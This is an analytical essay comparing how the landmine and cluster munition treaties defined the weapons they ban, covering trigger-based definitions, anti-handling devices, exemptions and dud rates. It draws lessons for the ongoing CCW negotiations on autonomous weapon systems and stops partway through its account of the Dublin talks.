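# What the landmine and cluster munition treaties teach about defining autonomous weapons

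## What do the two treaties ban, and where do talks on autonomous weapons stand?

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also known as the Ottawa Treaty, bans anti-personnel landmines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans most bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over an area. A large majority of the world's states belong to the first treaty and more than half belong to the second, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

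Governments are now trying to write rules for autonomous weapon systems. United Nations guidance, cited by the legal news service Jurist, describes these as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, though states still dispute the exact wording. Talks began in 2014 with informal meetings of experts. In September 2026 governments agreed on a working description, and in November they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument, without settling whether it will be legally binding.

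The older treaties are useful precedents because their drafters faced a similar problem. Each weapon came in many variants, some of which armed forces wanted to keep, and the drafters had to define it precisely enough for a defence ministry to tell which items in its depots it had to destroy. They also had few means of inspection and knew that several of the largest military powers would probably not join.

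### How mines and cluster munitions harm civilians

A landmine is ammunition placed under, on or near the ground that explodes at the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". This legal definition comes from the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. Soldiers can bury mines by hand or scatter them from aircraft, artillery or rockets. It usually takes the weight of a car or a tank to set off an anti-vehicle mine, while a footstep or a tug on a wire sets off an anti-personnel mine.

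A victim-activated mine is set off by the person or vehicle it strikes. With a command-detonated charge, an operator decides when to fire it and does so by wire or radio. Armies value victim activation because a minefield can guard ground at night and in fog with nobody present. But it also creates a legal problem. International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to direct force only at combatants and other military objectives. This is called the rule of distinction. A soldier with a rifle can apply the rule when he fires, but a soldier who lays a mine has to apply it in advance, to whoever walks there next week or in twenty years. A child gathering firewood can set off the mine just as an infantryman can.

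Armies can reduce the danger of minefields by fencing, mapping and later clearing them, and the older law on mines relied on such precautions. These precautions tend to fail when front lines move, maps go missing or the force that laid the mines ceases to exist. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). That count includes unexploded ordnance, as The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) notes, so it measures more than the harm done by the banned weapon. The civilian share of casualties is more telling, at 90 percent in 2024, and almost half of those civilians were children, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), a yearly survey by ICBL-CMC, the joint campaign coalition against landmines and cluster munitions.

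A cluster munition is a container that opens in the air and releases submunitions, often dozens and sometimes hundreds, over an area that can exceed several football pitches. Most types explode on impact. They endanger civilians during the attack because a cluster munition fired at soldiers in a village hits the whole village. They also endanger civilians afterwards, because some submunitions fail to explode and remain in fields, on roofs and in trees, where they can explode when someone ploughs over them or picks them up.

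At that point a dud behaves much like a mine, but only because it malfunctioned, whereas a mine is designed to be set off by its victim. The treaty drafters could therefore describe a mine by what sets it off, but that kind of description would have missed cluster munitions, whose makers meant every piece to explode immediately.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, almost nine in ten of them civilians, according to *Cluster munitions continue to harm civilians as global progress faces new challenges* (2026) by the Danish aid organisation DanChurchAid. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), another aid organisation, ranked the year as the second worst since the coalition's monitors began counting. Ukraine accounted for 927 of those casualties, or 87 percent, so the yearly total currently depends mostly on one war, between two states that never joined the convention. Unexploded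 submunitions also cause harm long after a war ends. Laos is the country most heavily contaminated by them, and teams are still clearing them although American bombing ended in 1973.

### What members have to do

Each treaty's members promise never under any circumstances to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer the weapon it bans. They must also destroy existing stocks, clear contaminated land and help people injured by the weapons. The deadlines below run from the date the treaty takes effect for each state.

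| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | September 1997, Oslo | May 2008, Dublin |
| Open for signature | December 1997, Ottawa | December 2008, Oslo |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Deadline to destroy stockpiles | 4 years | 8 years |
| Deadline to clear land | 10 years | 10 years |
| Members | 162 (June 2026) | 112 (April 2026) |

The deadlines come from ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) and *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). The cluster treaty obliges members to assist survivors, the families of the dead and injured, and affected communities, while the Mine Ban Treaty calls for help only from states "in a position to do so". The duty matters because most casualties survive. In 2024, these explosives killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit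 Ban Treaty* (2025). Clearance takes longest, and by mid-2026, 18 of the 28 cluster treaty members that had reported contaminated land had declared it cleared, according to a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) working paper.

A ban on possession is easier to check than a rule on use. If the law only requires commanders to use mines carefully, each case depends on a judgment made in the field, and outsiders will rarely learn enough to dispute it. If the law forbids states to own mines at all, an official can check a depot's inventory. But a ban on possession depends almost entirely on how it defines the weapon. Any item that meets the definition becomes illegal to use, make, store or sell, while none of these prohibitions apply to an item just outside it.

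Membership of the Mine Ban Treaty has recently fallen. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 members and 31 non-members in late 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left, citing regional security. The Diplomatic Insight, in *3 decades ban landmines kill thousands* (2026), put the total after their departure at 162 rather than the expected 161, so either one of the counts is slightly off or another state has joined. The cluster treaty has 112 members, according to a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) background sheet. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) counted twelve more states that had signed but not ratified it. It also reports that Lithuania was the first member to withdraw, on 6 March 2025.

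### The forum that both treaties bypassed

Both treaties were negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had seemed the natural place for them. The CCW is a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols, each on one type of weapon. Its 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. At a review conference in May 1996, members tightened the CCW's rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and they finished the text within a year. At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, a group of states asked for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions and did not get one. Norway then announced its own talks, the Oslo Process, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in eighteen months. Both sets of talks adopted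 rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and both went ahead without the states most likely to object.

### Autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014

CCW members also held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts (Expert Group), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The "experts" are in practice national delegations, and the group also decides by consensus.

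One worry behind the talks is again the rule of distinction, since a machine may be unable to tell, in real time, a fighting soldier from a wounded one whom the law protects. Swissinfo reported this concern ahead of the 2026 review conference. Observers disagree on whether such machines are already in use. Swissinfo noted that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm to reporters in 2026 that anyone had ever used one, but The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, says countries already use weapons that can select targets and apply force without human intervention. The disagreement may partly reflect missing evidence from the battlefield, but it surely also reflects the missing definition, because a drone that follows a target on its own after a pilot has picked it out may count under one wording and not under another.

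CCW members set the Expert Group's most recent mandate at their meeting of 15 to 17 November 2023. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), they told the group to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That wording allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidance to work on the same text and postpone their dispute over which it would become.

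The group met for ten days in each of the next three years under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who kept a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented. The full membership did little of the work. Its shortened annual meeting for 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 13 No. 5*.

On Friday 4 September 2026, the last day of its last session, the group adopted its report by consensus. The following week, In den Bosch described its contents to CCW members, in remarks recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains what the group calls a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems, a working description that does not yet have the standing of a treaty definition. In the report, the group also affirms that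 existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, calls for human judgment and control over them, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

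The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International.

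Members agreed that the Expert Group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group will recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol to the CCW or a non-binding framework, but members will choose only after the drafting is over. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcomed a mandate to "begin drafting an instrument" (release reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate. The group has made some progress by moving from collecting elements to writing a text, but any one of the 128 members can still refuse the result in 2028.

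The drafters have two years, a working description, and two earlier treaties that each defined a type of weapon in law. How far those treaties can guide them depends on how the weapons differ. A mine's fuse is a physical part that a technician can remove, examine to see what sets it off, and expect to work the same way in ten years. Autonomy is a function, which a software update could add to a drone or remove without any visible change. The contrast is only partial, because a mine also explodes without anyone deciding at that moment to fire. Which lessons, then, carry over from weapons that the law could define by a physical trigger to weapons that it would have to define by a function?

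## How did the landmine treaty define its weapon?

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its trigger. Article 2 covers mines that will injure, kill or incapacitate somebody and that are "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact" of a human being. The article does not mention the mine's size, its explosive charge or how long it stays active.

CCW members had already agreed on most of this wording in May 1996, when they revised their protocol on mines. Droege and Brehm (2025), two lawyers at the ICRC, call the two definitions "near-identical" in *Anti-personnel mines*. The difference that mattered was that the 1996 protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, and the governments that met in Oslo in September 1997 left out "primarily".

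### Article 2, phrase by phrase

The article builds on a general definition of a mine as a munition "designed to be placed under, on or near the ground" and set off by a person or a vehicle. The definition in the 1996 protocol had "placed" without "designed to be". Maslen and Herby (1998), who were both in the ICRC's delegation at Oslo, trace the added words to states that wanted the treaty to cover improvised bombs (*An international ban on anti-personnel mines*). The words do not clearly achieve this, because fighters often build such bombs from shells designed for something else. But delegates also accepted, on an Australian initiative, that the treaty prohibits devices improvised or adapted to serve as anti-personnel mines. A shell buried under a homemade pressure plate therefore counts as a mine because of how it functions.

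The word "designed" also excludes duds, including failed submunitions. In *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998), a report to the US Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee interpreted the same word in the 1996 text this way.

The words "exploded by" a person exclude command-detonated charges, because an operator fires those. "Presence, proximity or contact" covers pressure plates, tripwires, and sensors that detect a person without being touched. The drafters did not specify a triggering mechanism, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by inventing a new one.

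A smaller argument concerned the word "incapacitate" in the clause about injury. American officials worried that it might cover devices that merely stun people or signal their presence. They failed to get their narrower reading recorded at Oslo, and the Senate committee instead proposed a formal statement of it for the 1996 protocol.

The landmine treaty's drafters deliberately left time out of the definition. Under the 1996 protocol, armies may lay anti-personnel mines outside fenced and guarded areas if at least 90 percent of them destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up, such as a battery that runs down, must disable nearly all the rest within 120 days, so that no more than one in a thousand still works. Under Article 2 of the landmine treaty, a mine counts as anti-personnel whether it lasts four hours or thirty years. Droege and Brehm see no doubt that the drafters meant to include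 short-lived mines, which governments had debated at length before 1996.

Australia also proposed to exempt mines whose effects could be confined to combatants. The conference did not accept the proposal, at least partly because delegates believed that nobody had built such a mine or was developing one. They therefore never had to decide how the law should treat a mine that could distinguish combatants from civilians.

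### Why the drafters removed "primarily"

To stop enemy soldiers from lifting them, some anti-vehicle mines carry an anti-handling device, which explodes the mine when someone tampers with it. Because only people tamper with mines, a strict reader could conclude that such a mine is designed to be exploded by a person. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, CCW members added the word "primarily" to rule out that conclusion. Germany put this interpretation on record at the final session on behalf of about twenty delegations, and nobody contested it. Under the same interpretation, the word did not exempt any munition designed to do the job of an anti-personnel mine.

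The ICRC feared that governments would abuse the word "primarily" in the definition of an anti-personnel mine. As Maslen and Herby explain, a state could claim that a munition that was plainly an anti-personnel mine had some other "primary" purpose. Suppose that a company advertises a mine for use against light vehicles, but it explodes under a weight of 30 kilograms, so a child can set it off. If the company says that vehicles are the main target, an outsider can disprove this only by finding out what its engineers intended. The fear was reasonable, because in 1997 the US government asked for a definition that would exclude munitions "primarily designed" as anti-tank, anti-vehicle or runway-denial systems, although some of those systems contained anti-personnel mines.

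Austria, which wrote the successive drafts of the treaty, kept the word "primarily" in its first version in late 1996. When 111 governments discussed the text in Vienna in February 1997, opinion on the word was about evenly divided, with the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) pressing for deletion. Austria's second draft, dated 14 March, replaced it with a sentence modelled on the German statement, which provided that a mine designed for a vehicle "as opposed to a person" does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. In June, Sweden and the United Kingdom were still uneasy about departing from the 1996 text, while Ethiopia and others welcomed the change.

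The new sentence was better drafted. "Primarily" had protected one feature of anti-vehicle mines by loosening the definition of every mine, while the replacement names that feature and leaves the rest of the definition strict. The new sentence also exempts less than it appears to, because although the anti-handling device does not turn the weapon into an anti-personnel mine, the main fuse still might.

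### Anti-handling devices and innocent contact

The treaty exempted anti-handling devices, so its scope depended heavily on what counted as one. The 1996 protocol required the device to be part of the mine, linked or attached to it, or placed underneath, and to go off when someone tried to tamper with the mine. On 2 September 1997, the second day of the Oslo conference, the United Kingdom proposed adding attempts to "otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine, and the conference adopted the phrase.

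The word "intentionally" matters because without it, a manufacturer could fit an anti-vehicle mine with a trigger so delicate that a brush of the foot would fire it, call the trigger an anti-handling device, and lawfully sell a weapon that killed passers-by. Several states at Oslo relied on what they called the doctrine of the innocent act. They argued that if merely touching the mechanism can explode the mine, the mechanism is not an anti-handling device and the mine is banned.

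The difficulty is that a switch can detect movement but not whether the person meant to move the mine. Anti-vehicle mines scattered on the surface by aircraft or artillery often contain a mercury switch or an electronic sensor. Some react to touch, and others fire when the mine tilts by more than 20 to 40 degrees. A farmer who kicks the mine in long grass may tilt it as far as a soldier who is trying to disarm it.

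The ICRC invited government experts to Geneva in March 2001 to look for a technical answer, but they did not find one. According to the ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001), several thought it would be hard for any device to tell accidental contact from tampering. Many still saw a military need for such devices, because the mere possibility of one slows an enemy clearing a minefield, and the device itself keeps him from reusing the mines or studying their fuses. One expert questioned this need for carefully planned minefields, which defenders are supposed to watch and cover with fire anyway. The Gulf War was another reason for doubt, because tactics there called for breaking through minefields with ploughs and explosive charges instead of clearing them by hand.

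A fuse cannot apply the legal test in Article 2, so a government has to choose how sensitive its devices will be and judge whether innocent contact could set them off. The treaty gives no numerical threshold for sensitivity.

### The American mixed systems at Oslo

The United States announced only on 18 August 1997 that it would take full part in the Oslo negotiations. It brought five demands, including an exemption for the Korean peninsula, a long transition period and an easier right of withdrawal. Its demand on the definition concerned "mixed" systems, which scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together to keep enemy soldiers from easily walking up and clearing the anti-tank mines. The Air Force version of the Gator bomb held 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines. Each canister of the Volcano system, which troops could use from the ground or from a helicopter, held five anti-tank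 mines and one anti-personnel mine. The portable MOPMS dispenser held 17 and four.

American negotiators first sought an explicit exception for the anti-personnel mines in these packages. They also tried to bring the mines under the exemption for anti-handling devices by adding "or near" to the list of places where such a device could be. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, that change would have let the United States keep three of its anti-tank systems. The White House fact sheet *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (17 September 1997) accordingly described the smaller mines as "submunitions, i.e., anti-handling devices".

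The comparison has some basis, since both devices protect an anti-tank mine from people on foot. But an anti-handling device explodes when somebody interferes with the mine it protects, while a separate anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody walks by, even if that person doesn't know the anti-tank mine is there. Nobody specified how close counted as "near", either. One negotiator told Velin that the idea was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow" (*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, 1997).

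Some of the harshest criticism came from the majority of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, even though it opposed the Mine Ban Treaty and wanted to keep the mines. It called the administration's argument "diplomatically untenable". No other country, including Australia and South Korea, had accepted the argument. The committee also noted that President Clinton's own 1996 policy, the American export ban and the armed forces' manuals all treated these weapons as anti-personnel mines.

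Towards the end of the conference, the US delegation dropped its condition that mines in mixed systems must destroy themselves. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee warned that, if the proposal had passed in that form, any country could have filled canisters with hundreds of long-lasting, undetectable anti-personnel mines and made them lawful by adding a single anti-tank mine to each. Such repackaging was a realistic possibility. The committee estimated that, under the administration's policy, keeping the ADAM, an artillery-fired anti-personnel mine, would mean spending more than $200 million to put it into a mixed system, just so officials could stop calling it an anti-personnel mine.

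The Americans had a fair complaint about the treaty's exception for anti-tank mines. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, objected that it was "written in such a way that doesn't cover ours". The mines in the American systems destroyed themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and officials reported that in 32,000 tests only one had missed its time, by an hour. Other countries could keep anti-vehicle mines that stayed dangerous for decades, with anti-handling devices that lasted as long. The Senate committee's majority alleged that Austria had drafted the text to protect sales of its own device. If the aim was to ban the mines that did the most harm to civilians after a war, a limit on how long mines could stay active would have fit that aim better in some cases.

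Droege and Brehm counter that a self-destructing mine cannot distinguish between people while it is active, and that it probably fails more often in battle than in tests. Armies can scatter such mines in very large numbers, so even a low failure rate leaves many behind, and clearance teams have to treat every one as live. A legal rule based on what triggers a mine is also easier to check than one based on reliability, because an outsider can examine the fuse but usually has to rely on the army that owns the mine for a reliability figure.

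The American delegation withdrew its proposed changes without a vote when it saw that it would lose. Velin reported that African states, about a third of the participants, stayed united against exceptions and could deny the United States a two-thirds majority. Delegates accepted the final text on 18 September, and its definition of an anti-handling device did not include "or near".

### Anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off

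The treaty left open whether its definition covers anti-vehicle mines with a main fuse that a pedestrian can trigger. Such a fuse may be a tripwire across a road or a tilt rod, a thin mast that stands up from the mine and fires it when pushed over.

Governments can read Article 2 in two ways. On a design-based reading, a mine's intended target determines its status. A tilt-rod mine is meant for tanks, so it remains an anti-vehicle mine even if a shepherd sometimes walks into the rod. Supporters can cite the word "designed" and the phrase about a vehicle "as opposed to a person". On an effect-based reading, a mine's status depends on whether a person can set it off by ordinary behaviour. This reading fits the deletion of "primarily", which would have little purpose if a mine's main target still determined its status. It also fits the agreement that an improvised device counts as a mine if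 it functions as one. At the 2001 meeting, one expert restated his country's position that an anti-vehicle mine that explodes on inadvertent contact must count as an anti-personnel mine.

I find neither reading conclusive.

Each side can find support in the text, and the findings of the 2001 meeting suggest that the answer may well differ from fuse to fuse.

The experts assessed each type of fuse. A pull of one to four kilograms triggers a tripwire, and they concluded that a person could set off any mine with only a tripwire, however it was designed. They also knew of no particular military purpose for tripwires on anti-vehicle mines, and several said that governments should regard anti-vehicle mines with tripwires as anti-personnel mines. The experts were equally wary of breakwires, fine wires that fire the mine when they snap.

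Tilt rods were harder to judge. The rod acts as a lever, so a push of as little as 1.5 kilograms can fire it, and the experts could hardly imagine a version that was safe for pedestrians and still worked. But the rod is clearly useful against vehicles. It catches a tank anywhere across its width, whereas a pressure plate works only under a wheel or track. The rod also needs no battery, which helps in snow and ice. Several experts suggested replacing tilt rods with combinations of sensors, but the meeting's summary records no call to reclassify the mines that have them. The design-based reading is therefore more plausible for a tilt rod than for a tripwire, because the only reliable property of a tripwire is that anyone can trip it.

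Even a numerical limit can be hard to set, as it was for pressure fuses. Some anti-vehicle mines explode under 10 kilograms. Some experts strongly recommended a minimum of 150 kilograms, because they calculated that the lightest military target, a dispatch rider on a motorcycle, weighs at least 175. Others objected that the pressure needed in the field can differ greatly from the manufacturer's figure, and that some vehicles press on the ground more lightly than a person does. A better design would respond to the area under pressure as well as the weight. One existing mine required 150 to 200 kilograms spread over 300 millimetres of its fuse, which a tyre or track can supply but a foot cannot.

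### Four weapons under both wordings

The table shows how the 1996 and 1997 definitions apply to four weapons. The Claymore is a charge placed above ground that sprays fragments in one direction. Soldiers can fire it themselves through a cable or rig it to a tripwire.

| Weapon | 1996 protocol: "primarily designed" | 1997 treaty: "designed" |
|---|---|---|
| Buried mine that a footstep sets off | Anti-personnel mine, lawful under conditions | Anti-personnel mine, banned |
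| Claymore on a command wire | Not a mine, but subject to rules on "other devices" | Not a mine, outside the ban |
| Claymore on a tripwire | Anti-personnel mine, with looser rules for 72 hours | Anti-personnel mine, banned |
| Anti-vehicle mine with a tilt rod | Anti-vehicle mine | Disputed |

The 1996 protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, while the Mine Ban Treaty omits "primarily". A buried mine whose only purpose is to explode under a person meets both definitions. The legal consequences differ because the protocol regulates the mine's use, while the treaty prohibits the weapon altogether.

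A Claymore has the same explosive and casing whether it is fired by command wire or tripwire. When a soldier watches the approach and fires it by command wire, it is not a mine under either the 1996 protocol or the Mine Ban Treaty. When it is set to fire if someone walks into a tripwire, both classify it as an anti-personnel mine. The 1996 protocol allows tripwired Claymores for up to 72 hours, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee defended by arguing that small units needed the protection and that these weapons had caused little of the civilian harm. The Mine Ban Treaty has no such allowance. No one can therefore tell from an inventory of a thousand Claymores whether a member intends to comply, because that depends on how its soldiers will set them up. Software creates the same difficulty with autonomous weapons.

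Only the tilt-rod mine changes category depending on whether the definition includes the word "primarily". Under the 1996 wording, which includes it, the owner can settle the question by answering that tanks are the primary target. The 1997 wording drops the word, so the owner has to explain why a fuse that any pedestrian can trigger was not "designed" to be triggered by one.

### The failed talks on anti-vehicle mines

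Members of the Mine Ban Treaty discussed sensitive fuses in 2000 but could not agree to work towards a common understanding. The United States supported stricter rules in another forum, the CCW, where it began an effort with Denmark in 2001 to regulate anti-vehicle mines, according to Arms Control Today's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters*. By the end of 2005 the United States was losing patience, and one American official said it was "not credible to say there is a problem but then do perpetual negotiations".

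The main obstacles were whether anti-vehicle mines had to be detectable and how long they could stay active. Some delegations wanted binding rules on both, but others replied that these would weaken their defences for little humanitarian gain. The coordinator of the talks tried to save what he could in a draft, reproduced in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006). The draft sorted fuses into three categories and put tripwires, breakwires and tilt rods in the worst one, for fuses that no design could keep from being too sensitive.

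The draft's list of fuses largely matched what the experts had found in 2001, but it was in an annex that states would apply voluntarily. An alternative text would have removed the list and asked only for better fuses in future production, as far as feasible. The draft also brought back the phrase "primarily designed", this time in the definitions of both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. Under the draft, a tilt-rod mine would have counted as an anti-vehicle mine with an inadvisable fuse.

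CCW members could not reach consensus even on this. Reaching Critical Will reported that their review conference of November 2006 declined to open negotiations on cluster munitions and ended with a promise to discuss anti-vehicle mines further, with two days set aside in 2007. According to the United Nations record, South Korea's delegate regretted that members were not really willing even to negotiate. Eleven states, including the United States, issued their own joint declaration on anti-vehicle mines.

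Each government decided for itself how to classify sensitive fuses. By the 2001 meeting, one country had reclassified a breakwire mine as an anti-personnel mine and destroyed it, and others were removing tripwires and tilt rods from their arsenals. But a government that preferred the design-based reading could keep the same weapons and report that it had no anti-personnel mines.

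## How did the cluster munition treaty decide what to exempt?

The Convention on Cluster Munitions starts with a broad definition and then lists what falls outside it. Under Article 2, a conventional munition counts as a cluster munition if its purpose is to "disperse or release explosive submunitions" that weigh under 20 kilograms apiece. The drafters defined the weapon by its release of submunitions in the air because a trigger would not have distinguished it from other weapons. Britain reprinted the wording in its implementing law, under the heading *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010).

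Three exclusions follow. The first covers munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff (material that confuses radar), along with those designed exclusively for air defence. The second covers munitions that produce electrical or electronic effects. The third, Article 2(2)(c), is the only one that exempts explosive weapons for use against targets on the ground, and such a weapon has to meet five conditions:

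- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a "single target object".
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it has not exploded.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out.

A weapon that does not meet all of the conditions is illegal for members. None of the conditions concerns how often submunitions fail to explode, although several governments had wanted a limit on the failure rate to be the main test.

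### Who had to prove what

In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase won wide support because it left open whether all cluster munitions caused such harm or only some did. Governments that owned newer models preferred to read it as only some. That reading would have divided cluster munitions into good and bad types and required critics to prove the harm done by each type they wanted to ban.

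The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, pressed for a different order, in which governments would define the weapon, ban it, and then discuss exclusions. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), by a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who followed the talks from inside, traces how this order prevailed. The draft for the Vienna conference of December 2007 dropped the words about unacceptable harm and banned every munition that releases explosive submunitions. It left the exclusions blank, with three lettered lines of dots after the words "It does not mean the following". A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose words for one of the blanks and defend them in front of everyone else.

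About fifteen states, mostly military allies of the United States, disliked this arrangement. Other delegations called this group, which included Britain, France, Germany and Japan, the "like-minded". A much larger group, many of them in Africa and Latin America, wanted no exclusions for explosive submunitions and became known as the "teetotallers". Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on definitions, first dealt with harmless items such as flares. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) recounts that only one blank remained by the end of the Vienna conference.

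The academic Brian Rappert and Richard Moyes, one of the coalition's negotiators, consider this structure the most important precedent in the treaty. Under the general law of war, critics of a weapon usually have to show that its harm to civilians outweighs its military value, and armies hold much of the evidence on both. Article 2 put the burden of proof on those who wanted an exemption. In *Correspondence*, a reply to the political scientist Elvira Rosert, Rappert and Moyes (2009) add that it also spared the negotiators from weighing military value against humanitarian concerns each time.

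Rosert had objected that landmine campaigners also reversed the burden of proof. Rappert and Moyes answered that the landmine campaign had not done so formally, through the layout of the text. The drafting history supports them, since the Mine Ban Treaty's drafters took a definition from the CCW and tightened it, without leaving blanks for others to fill in.

Her other objection is harder to answer. A "categorical" ban on cluster munitions is circular if governments simply declare that the weapons they want to keep are not cluster munitions. Rappert and Moyes conceded that no natural boundary exists and that the exclusions served the interests of certain states. They defended the definition on the practical ground that, to the best of their knowledge, it covered every weapon of this kind documented to have caused civilian casualties. That is a good reason to think the line was not arbitrary,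 but it cannot show whether weapons that armies had hardly used should have been banned.

### The dispute over failure rates

The like-minded states most favoured an exemption for reliable submunitions. Some proposed to exempt any type with a self-destruct mechanism, and others wanted a maximum failure rate, usually 1 percent. Their best example was the Israeli M85, a small artillery submunition with a self-destruct mechanism. According to Norwegian People's Aid, an aid organisation that clears mines and submunitions, many countries, including Norway, bought such submunitions because makers' tests showed failure rates as low as 1 percent.

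Israel fired M85 submunitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, and a team of specialists examined what remained. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) put the failure rate there at about 10 percent. The three sites with enough data for firm conclusions had rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent. The team left out cases where a whole container had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the rates.

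Three sites are a small sample, and the team had a stake in the result. Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which wanted a ban, and the Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the study. But Colin King was a former British bomb disposal officer and Ove Dullum a Norwegian defence scientist, and the failure rate was still clearly above 1 percent at the sites with weaker data. The team also reported that the M85 failed significantly less often than American submunitions without self-destruct mechanisms, which helped the other side, though they could not tell how much of the difference the mechanism explained.

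The M85's impact fuse and self-destruct mechanism were less independent than they seemed. Both work only if a slide inside the submunition moves into position after the spin of the shell has helped to arm it. The slide may never move if the submunition is dented as it leaves the shell, hit by a fragment or damaged by too much spin. Stronger firing charges spin the shell faster and so produce more duds. Tests had missed much of this, partly because testers used hard ground, where the impact fuse nearly always works and the self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed. When asked at an ICRC expert meeting in April 2007 why Norway did not test under more realistic conditions, Dullum replied that doing so regularly would leave the country with a large unexploded ordnance problem.

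The parties also did not always count duds the same way. Some makers and governments gave a "dangerous" or "hazardous" dud rate, which leaves out duds that have not armed. Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* gives the example of testers who fire 5,000 submunitions and find 350 duds, a failure rate of 7 percent. If only 35 of those duds are armed, the dangerous dud rate is 0.7 percent, and the weapon passes a 1 percent test. Yet King and colleagues found that forces equivalent to rough handling could arm an unarmed M85 submunition and then set it off.

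Even a true failure rate of 1 percent leaves many duds when many submunitions are fired. A launcher that fires twelve American M26 rockets, each carrying 644 submunitions, releases 7,728. At a failure rate of 1 percent, about 77 of them fail to explode, and at 10 percent about 773. If every submunition that Israel used in southern Lebanon had met the 1 percent standard, roughly 40,000 duds would still have remained, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025). The organisation reissued the M85 study that year because Lithuania had justified leaving the treaty partly by pointing to safer submunitions.

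American experience suggests that the standard was also hard to meet. In 2001 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, ordered that from the 2005 fiscal year new submunitions must fail less than 1 percent of the time. The M30 rocket, which carries 404 submunitions, then received a waiver that allowed failure rates of 2 percent at its best range and 4 percent at shorter and longer ranges. Borrie calculates that a volley of twelve M30s could leave more than 190 duds and still comply with the waiver. Failure rates became contentious again in 2023, when the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine.

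The worst problem for a treaty was checking compliance, as it had been with self-destructing mines. King and colleagues saw no accurate way to tell whether a given type met a percentage limit. The five conditions mostly avoid this problem, because an inspector can count a munition's submunitions, weigh one and look for a battery and an electronic fuse. The team presented its findings at the Vienna conference, and Borrie credits them with effectively winning the argument over the burden of proof. Slovakia, Switzerland and Britain still defended self-destruct mechanisms at the next conference, with little success.

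### How Dublin settled on five conditions

Delegates arrived in Dublin in May 2008 with several proposals for the last blank in the draft definition. Different proposals would have exempted weapons with self-destruct mechanisms, sensors or only a few submunitions, or weapons that crews fire directly at a target they can see. Many described weapons that the delegation's own army already stocked. MacKay kept the meetings open to the ICRC, the UN and campaigners, and often asked King for a technical opinion when a government made a claim about its weapon.

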